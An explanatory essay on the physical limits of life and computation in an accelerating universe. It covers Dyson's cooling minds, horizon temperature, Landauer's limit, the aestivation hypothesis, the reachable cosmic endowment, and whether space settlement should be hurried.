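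Dyson's example is Hoyle's cloud, which uses the movements of its dust grains to think, even when each grain is in its lowest internal state. The electric and gravitational energies between grains fall as 1/L, where L is the size of the cloud, so the cloud expands as it cools and the grains' typical speed falls as L^(-1/2). The number of quantum states open to each grain is proportional to (size × speed)^3, so it grows as L^(3/2). A larger, colder cloud therefore has more states to use, and no fixed energy gap ever stops it from thinking.

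Dyson's reply answers the argument about the gap well, because that argument applies only to devices of fixed size and his cloud grows. The distinction between analog and digital explains less than he suggests. He has not shown that such a cloud could think, and his reply does not address the risk of a fatal fault.

Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), also answer the argument about the gap. The distance to the horizon limits how long a wave can be, which sets a minimum energy. If the horizon keeps receding, that minimum keeps falling and new states become available. They call this speculative, and one weakness is that a wave as long as the distance to the horizon is useful only to something of comparable size. The gap in a small computer depends on the computer's own size and materials, so it would not shrink as the horizon receded.

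### What a lowest temperature changes

Krauss and Starkman's remaining argument needs a cosmological constant, and it is much harder to escape. The horizon that such a constant creates, at a fixed distance R of roughly 17 billion light-years, should give off faint thermal radiation like a black hole's, with a temperature of

T = ħc / (2πkR) ≈ 2.2 × 10^-30 K.

Dyson's recipe works only if the temperature keeps falling forever, but R stays the same, so this horizon temperature never falls. A refrigerator could make something colder, but running it would take more energy than the cooling would save.

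The decisive step takes one line. Each moment of experience costs at least kQT, so

number of moments ≤ E / (kQT).

With finite energy E and a lowest temperature T, a civilization can have only a finite number of moments of thought. (The factor ln 2 from Landauer's limit would change this number only slightly.) Hibernation does not help, because it spreads the moments out without reducing the energy each one requires.

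Converting one solar mass entirely into energy would give 1.8 × 10^47 joules, enough for a society with Q = 10^33 at 2.2 × 10^-30 K to live through about 6 × 10^66 moments. By the scaling hypothesis, each moment would last 4 × 10^24 years, so living through them one after another would take more than 10^91 years. If protons decay, the society would have to store its energy in something other than ordinary matter for nearly all of that time.

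The limit also would not matter for a very long time. A society that followed Dyson's schedule, starting at 300 K today, would not reach the horizon temperature until about 10^96 years from now, late in the Black Hole Era. Until then, proton decay and the failure of the alarm clocks meant to wake it from hibernation would be greater threats.

A mind that erased almost nothing would have a much smaller Q, so it could get more moments out of the same energy. But it would still make errors, some caused by the horizon's radiation. Correcting an error means erasing the record of it, so each moment would still use some energy. A mind that never erased anything would eventually run out of new states and repeat itself.

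Noyes and Lindesay, in *Scientific Eschatology*, suggest that a sufficiently clever society might focus the horizon's radiation on a boiler, make it hotter than the horizon and run an engine from it forever. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, because no arrangement of mirrors can use thermal radiation to heat a target above the temperature of the source. Krauss and Starkman had already concluded that this radiation could not be a perpetual source of free energy.

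Noyes and Lindesay make a stronger case about memory. Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile for anyone who had to erase their origins to make room for new experiences. He proposed storing records in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which astronomers could measure to more and more digits as space expanded. The capacity would grow without limit, though only as the logarithm of time. With a cosmological constant, however, the stars eventually pass out of reach, and the maximum entropy of the region inside the horizon limits any memory there to about 5 × 10^122 bits.

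### Do the replies survive?

None of the replies to Krauss and Starkman allows life to continue forever if dark energy is constant. Dyson's cloud could not expand forever. Accelerating expansion pulls harder on larger objects, so a cloud of one solar mass held together by gravity would break up once its radius reached about 360 light-years. Electric forces might hold a larger cloud together, but it could not grow beyond the horizon.

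Freese and Kinney accept that life cannot last forever in a universe with a cosmological constant, and ask what happens if dark energy instead becomes less dense as the universe expands. If w, its ratio of pressure to energy density, is constant and even slightly above −1, the horizon recedes in proportion to the age of the universe and its temperature falls as 1/t. This is faster than Dyson's strategy allows life to cool, so the strategy works again. It can also work for some dark energy with a changing w, provided the horizon temperature falls faster than t^(-1/3).

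This shows how much depends on w being exactly −1, which no measurement can establish. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) still lists dark energy's properties among those not measured well enough to predict the universe's fate. But weakening dark energy would remove only the lower limit on temperature. Freese and Kinney still expect memory to be finite as long as the expansion accelerates, and conclude that life might continue forever, though no individual could.

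In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* (2003), Barrow and Hervik propose a new source of energy. If space expands at slightly different rates in different directions, light travelling in one direction cools faster than light travelling in another. The temperature difference can drive an engine, however small the difference in expansion. They calculate that in a negatively curved universe of this kind, the total entropy an engine could produce, and so the information it could process, grows without limit.

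Their scheme fails with a cosmological constant, which smooths out differences in expansion exponentially fast, and they expect the same from any stable dark energy that keeps the expansion accelerating. Freese and Kinney's hopeful case therefore doesn't help the scheme. Even in a suitable universe, the machinery would have to spread out as space expands, because the calculation adds up entropy over a region that grows with space. Krauss and Starkman's argument about collecting energy gives reason to doubt that a single civilization could do this.

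## How much could a civilization reach and compute?

If dark energy is constant, a civilization can use only a finite amount of energy and have only a finite number of thoughts. Both totals depend first on how much matter it can reach. Writers on the long-run future use the term "cosmic endowment" for all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. To estimate it, they take the available time from the timeline. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits the matter within reach, and the philosopher Toby Ord has calculated where that limit lies.

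### The reachable region

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) finds that light sent from Earth today could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years. This region, the "affectable universe", holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. We can see the rest only because their light left long ago.

The reachable region has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year per year when measured on a grid that expands with space. Because volume varies with the cube of the radius, the region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would put 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, 100 million years 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. After some 150 billion years, nothing could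 leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds to ours. Ord splits cosmic history at that date into an era of connection and an era of isolation.

At a steady tenth of the speed of light, a civilization could reach a tenth of the distance that light could, and a thousandth of the matter. Its ships would need propulsion to hold that speed, because the expansion of space slows any craft that coasts. Ord estimates that a coasting ship can lose up to half its range.

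Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* puts the number of stars within reach at 4 × 10^20, *A Map of the Universe* at about 2 × 10^21, and Ord's paper at between 10^21 and 10^23. All three estimates assume a cosmological constant. If dark energy is weakening, as the DESI results hint, the reachable region could be larger. Ord expects it to remain finite as long as w stays below −1/3, because the expansion would still accelerate.

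### From stars to lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned such star counts into numbers of people in his essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the essay he counted only the Virgo Supercluster, which contains the Local Group, while in the book he counted everything that fast probes could reach.

| Estimate | Stars | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
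| 2003, biological | 10^13 | 10^10 people per star | 10^23 people at a time |
| 2003, simulated | 10^13 | 10^42 operations per second per star, 10^17 per mind | 10^38 minds at a time |
| 2014, planets | up to 2 × 10^20 | One star in ten has a habitable planet, with a billion people for a billion years | 10^35 lives in total |
| 2014, space habitats | up to 2 × 10^20 | People live inside large rotating cylinders | 10^43 lives in total |
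| 2014, simulated | up to 2 × 10^20 | 10^47 operations per second per star for 10^18 seconds, 10^27 per life | 10^58 lives in total |

Bostrom's figure of 2 × 10^20 stars requires probes that travel at 99 percent of the speed of light. At 50 percent, the figure falls to 6 × 10^18. It falls faster than the cube of the speed because his probes coast.

The largest totals depend on simulated minds. Bostrom assumes that a computer running a sufficiently detailed model of a brain would have experiences like a person's. He imagines each star surrounded by solar collectors that power such computers. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to his book, gives the total computation as at least 10^85 operations, enough for those 10^58 lives. Readers who doubt that simulated minds would be conscious can use the figures in the biological rows, which are smaller by at least fifteen powers of ten.

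Bostrom presents 10^58 as a lower bound, but it requires nearly perfect hardware. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts, and 10^47 operations per second is close to the number of bits that this power could erase at room temperature under Landauer's limit. But Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, takes 10^12 calculations per joule as a realistic efficiency for AI hardware in 2026, at which the Sun's whole output would support 3.8 × 10^38 calculations per second. With that hardware, Bostrom's total would drop to around 10^50 lives. Part of the gap is a difference in units, since one calculation on ordinary numbers involves many bit operations.

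The estimate is, however, conservative about time. It uses 10^18 seconds of starlight, about 30 billion years, whereas the smallest stars last for trillions of years and their remnants for far longer.

### Three limits on computation

The first limit concerns speed. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system of energy E to change into a distinguishably different state, and this gives at most

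operations per second = 2E / (πħ).

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied the formula to one kilogram of matter, counting all of its mass as energy, and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors does not change the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly. Ordinary laptops are far slower than this limit because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to store each bit.

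Lloyd's limit counts every operation, including reversible ones that give off no heat. Landauer's limit sets a separate maximum for erasures:

erasures = E / (kT ln 2).

At today's background temperature of 2.7 K, erasing one bit takes 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, so the 1.8 × 10^47 joules in one solar mass could erase 7 × 10^69 bits. At the horizon temperature of 2.2 × 10^-30 K, the same energy could erase nearly 10^100 bits.

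For most purposes, the limit on erasures matters far more than the limit on speed. A kilogram of matter could perform 5 × 10^50 operations in one second, but at 2.7 K its energy would be enough for only about 3.5 × 10^39 erasures in total. A computer running at Lloyd's speed would therefore have to make almost every step reversible.

The third limit applies to a civilization that wants to collect its results in one place. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), imagine self-replicating machines that spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, convert the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Only machines within half the distance to the horizon can get a signal back, which leaves an eighth of the volume. The expansion of the universe stretches the returning light, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. The home base receives 1/64 of the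 energy that the matter inside the horizon holds today, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. A correction for the universe's present mix of matter and dark energy would roughly double this.

Dividing the uncorrected figure by the energy needed to erase one bit at the horizon temperature gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10^120 bits. This is a few hundred times less than the maximum entropy of the region inside the horizon, because most of the energy never reaches the civilization's home. Computing on the spot and sending back only the answers yields about a sixth of the total, since distant machines soon lose contact. By coincidence, *Computational capacity of the universe* also gives 10^120 as the maximum number of operations the universe can have performed since the Big Bang.

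Krauss and Starkman use their limit to calculate that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, must end within about 600 years. In that time, doubling every 18 months would multiply computing power by about 10^120 in 400 doublings. The limit assumes that processing each bit requires an erasure, so reversible computing could get around it, though correcting errors would still require erasure.

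### Waiting for the cold

Since erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, a civilization might get more computation from its energy by saving it for later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes this as an answer to the Fermi question of why we see no aliens. Old civilizations may have spread across large regions, secured their resources and gone dormant until the universe cools. The proposal is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the sleep of animals that avoid hot summers. Dyson's civilizations also hibernated, but they did so to shed heat.

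The gain could be as large as the ratio of the two temperatures, about 10^30. Sandberg and colleagues point out that, with a gain that large, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would eventually support more computation than a civilization could get by using the whole observable universe today.

The wait would be short by the standards of the timeline. The background radiation cools in proportion to the expansion of space. It has to cool by a factor of about 10^30, or e^69, and space grows by a factor of e every 17 billion years, so this takes about 1.2 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues put the date at 1.4 trillion years, as does Ord. Many red dwarfs will still be burning then, so a civilization might wait somewhat longer for nearby stars to fade, or shield itself from their light. The background would be no colder in the Dark Era, in decade 100, than in decade 12.

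In practice a civilization would gain much less than 10^30, because its own activity would keep it warm. By Sandberg and colleagues' formula, a spherical civilization with a radius of 160 million light-years, about the size of a supercluster, would stay at 3 × 10^-11 K if it used a single watt, about 10^19 times the horizon temperature. It could get closer to the horizon temperature only by computing ever more slowly. At about 10^-30 K, it would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from each erased bit.

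Proton decay limits how much a civilization can gain by waiting for the universe to cool. If such a civilization spreads the energy in a supercluster's ordinary matter evenly over 10^37 years, Adams and Laughlin's representative proton lifetime, the same formula gives a working temperature of about 8 × 10^-7 K. The gain over computing today then shrinks from 10^30 to a few million. The background becomes that cold within a few hundred billion years, so there would be little reason to wait the full trillion. Sandberg and colleagues' schedule, which runs at 10^-8 K and achieves 10^93 erasures, would take 5.7 × 10^44 years, and most of the matter would decay long before it finished.

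Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilization need not send its waste entropy into the sky. The present universe is full of systems that have not reached their maximum entropy, and these can absorb it. For example, an engine running between two blocks of matter at different temperatures can power the erasing of bits and push the entropy into the colder block until the temperatures are equal. The number of erasures depends only on how far the blocks were from maximum entropy, not on the temperature of the sky, so a civilization could start computing now.

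This early work also leaves the later gain intact, because the heat stays in the blocks and the civilization can still release it into a much colder sky. According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a uniform temperature. Under those conditions, their model supports Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion that a civilization can erase far more bits by releasing a stock of heat all at once into the coldest sky than by releasing it gradually as the sky cools.

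The objection undermines the aestivation hypothesis as an explanation for the empty sky, but erasing information still takes less energy in the cold. The empty sky also becomes harder to explain, because starlight that escapes today releases heat while the universe is still relatively warm, so a civilization planning for the cold would want to enclose or extinguish its stars as early as possible. Sandberg and colleagues think the loss from ordinary starlight is too small to be worth preventing. Bennett and colleagues add that both arguments may fail in the real universe, where the background radiation thins out as it cools and may eventually be unable to absorb heat fast enough.

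### Stars and black holes as fuel

The eras in Adams and Laughlin's timeline end when undisturbed matter runs out of ways to release energy. A civilization could change this schedule, because stars use their fuel inefficiently. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07 percent of its mass as energy over its life.

A civilization could make stellar fuel last longer by taking stars apart. Ten red dwarfs made from the Sun's gas would shine for about ten trillion years instead of the Sun's ten billion. A civilization could also store the hydrogen in bodies too small to ignite and fuse it as needed. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 percent of its mass as energy, so the hydrogen in one Sun would supply humanity's present power use of about 20 trillion watts for 10^24 years. By then, the last natural stars would have been burned out for ten billion times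 as long as they shone, and the galaxy would have dispersed.

Black holes are better sources of power. Matter spiralling into one is heated by friction and radiates energy before it crosses the horizon. Ord gives the yield as 5.7 percent of the matter's mass, and general relativity allows up to 42 percent if the hole spins as fast as possible. At 5.7 percent, four grams of matter per second would cover humanity's present energy use. Hawking radiation is negligible by comparison, at about 10^-28 watts for a hole of one solar mass, so a civilization in the Black Hole Era would need to have kept some matter to drop in.

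A civilization could also, in principle, extract up to 29 percent of a spinning black hole's mass as energy by slowing its spin. This store of energy could last many powers of ten longer than protons, but the machinery to tap it would have to be made of something other than atoms. The converters that Krauss and Starkman imagine would be the most efficient, turning matter entirely into radiation by squeezing it into tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once. Nobody knows how to make such holes, which would each weigh roughly 20 micrograms.

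Sandberg and colleagues also consider bringing in matter from beyond a supercluster before cosmic expansion carries it away. If a civilization could burn any kind of matter to move the rest, it might collect about 2,700 times what the supercluster already holds, but it would use up more than 92 percent of the matter within its reach. Dark matter and thin gas, which according to Ord make up 98 percent of all matter, may well be useless as fuel. In that case, the yield would fall by another factor of a hundred.

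Better engineering would not remove the remaining limits. It could not bring back galaxies that have passed out of reach, and no known process stops protons from decaying. The horizon temperature would still set the minimum energy needed to erase each bit.

### Is there any hurry?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that safety should come before speed in settling space, even though he estimates that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses about 10^29 potential simulated lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the timing of settlement by only years or decades. He calculates that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

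In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) likewise rejects "a grand strategy of haste", because the choice depends on the share of the endowment lost each year. If value grows in proportion to resources, the size of the endowment multiplies both the loss from delay and the benefit of safety, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A delay of five hundred years would lose one ten-millionth of the reachable galaxies. If that time reduced the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the benefit would be about a hundred thousand times the loss.

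Bostrom grants that speed matters more to someone who cares only about people already alive, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. Safety still matters, though, because a catastrophe would kill them too.

Competition is a better argument for early expansion than the lost galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues expect early civilizations to claim larger regions and to be able to shut out later ones. If rivals are nearby, a civilization that starts late could lose far more than one part in five billion a year. Bennett and colleagues' analysis adds to the incentive, since as the sky cools, even matter at a uniform temperature becomes useful to whoever controls it.

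Expansion could also make a civilization safer. Ord compares scattered settlements to a species, which can survive the death of any one organism. *The Precipice* puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. That is 5,000 times the fraction of galaxies lost each year, so the main drawback of staying on one planet is the chance of dying there. The book also puts the total risk for this century at about one in six, nearly all of it from human activity. Settlements would offer less protection against some of these dangers, because war and destructive ideologies can spread between worlds that remain in contact.
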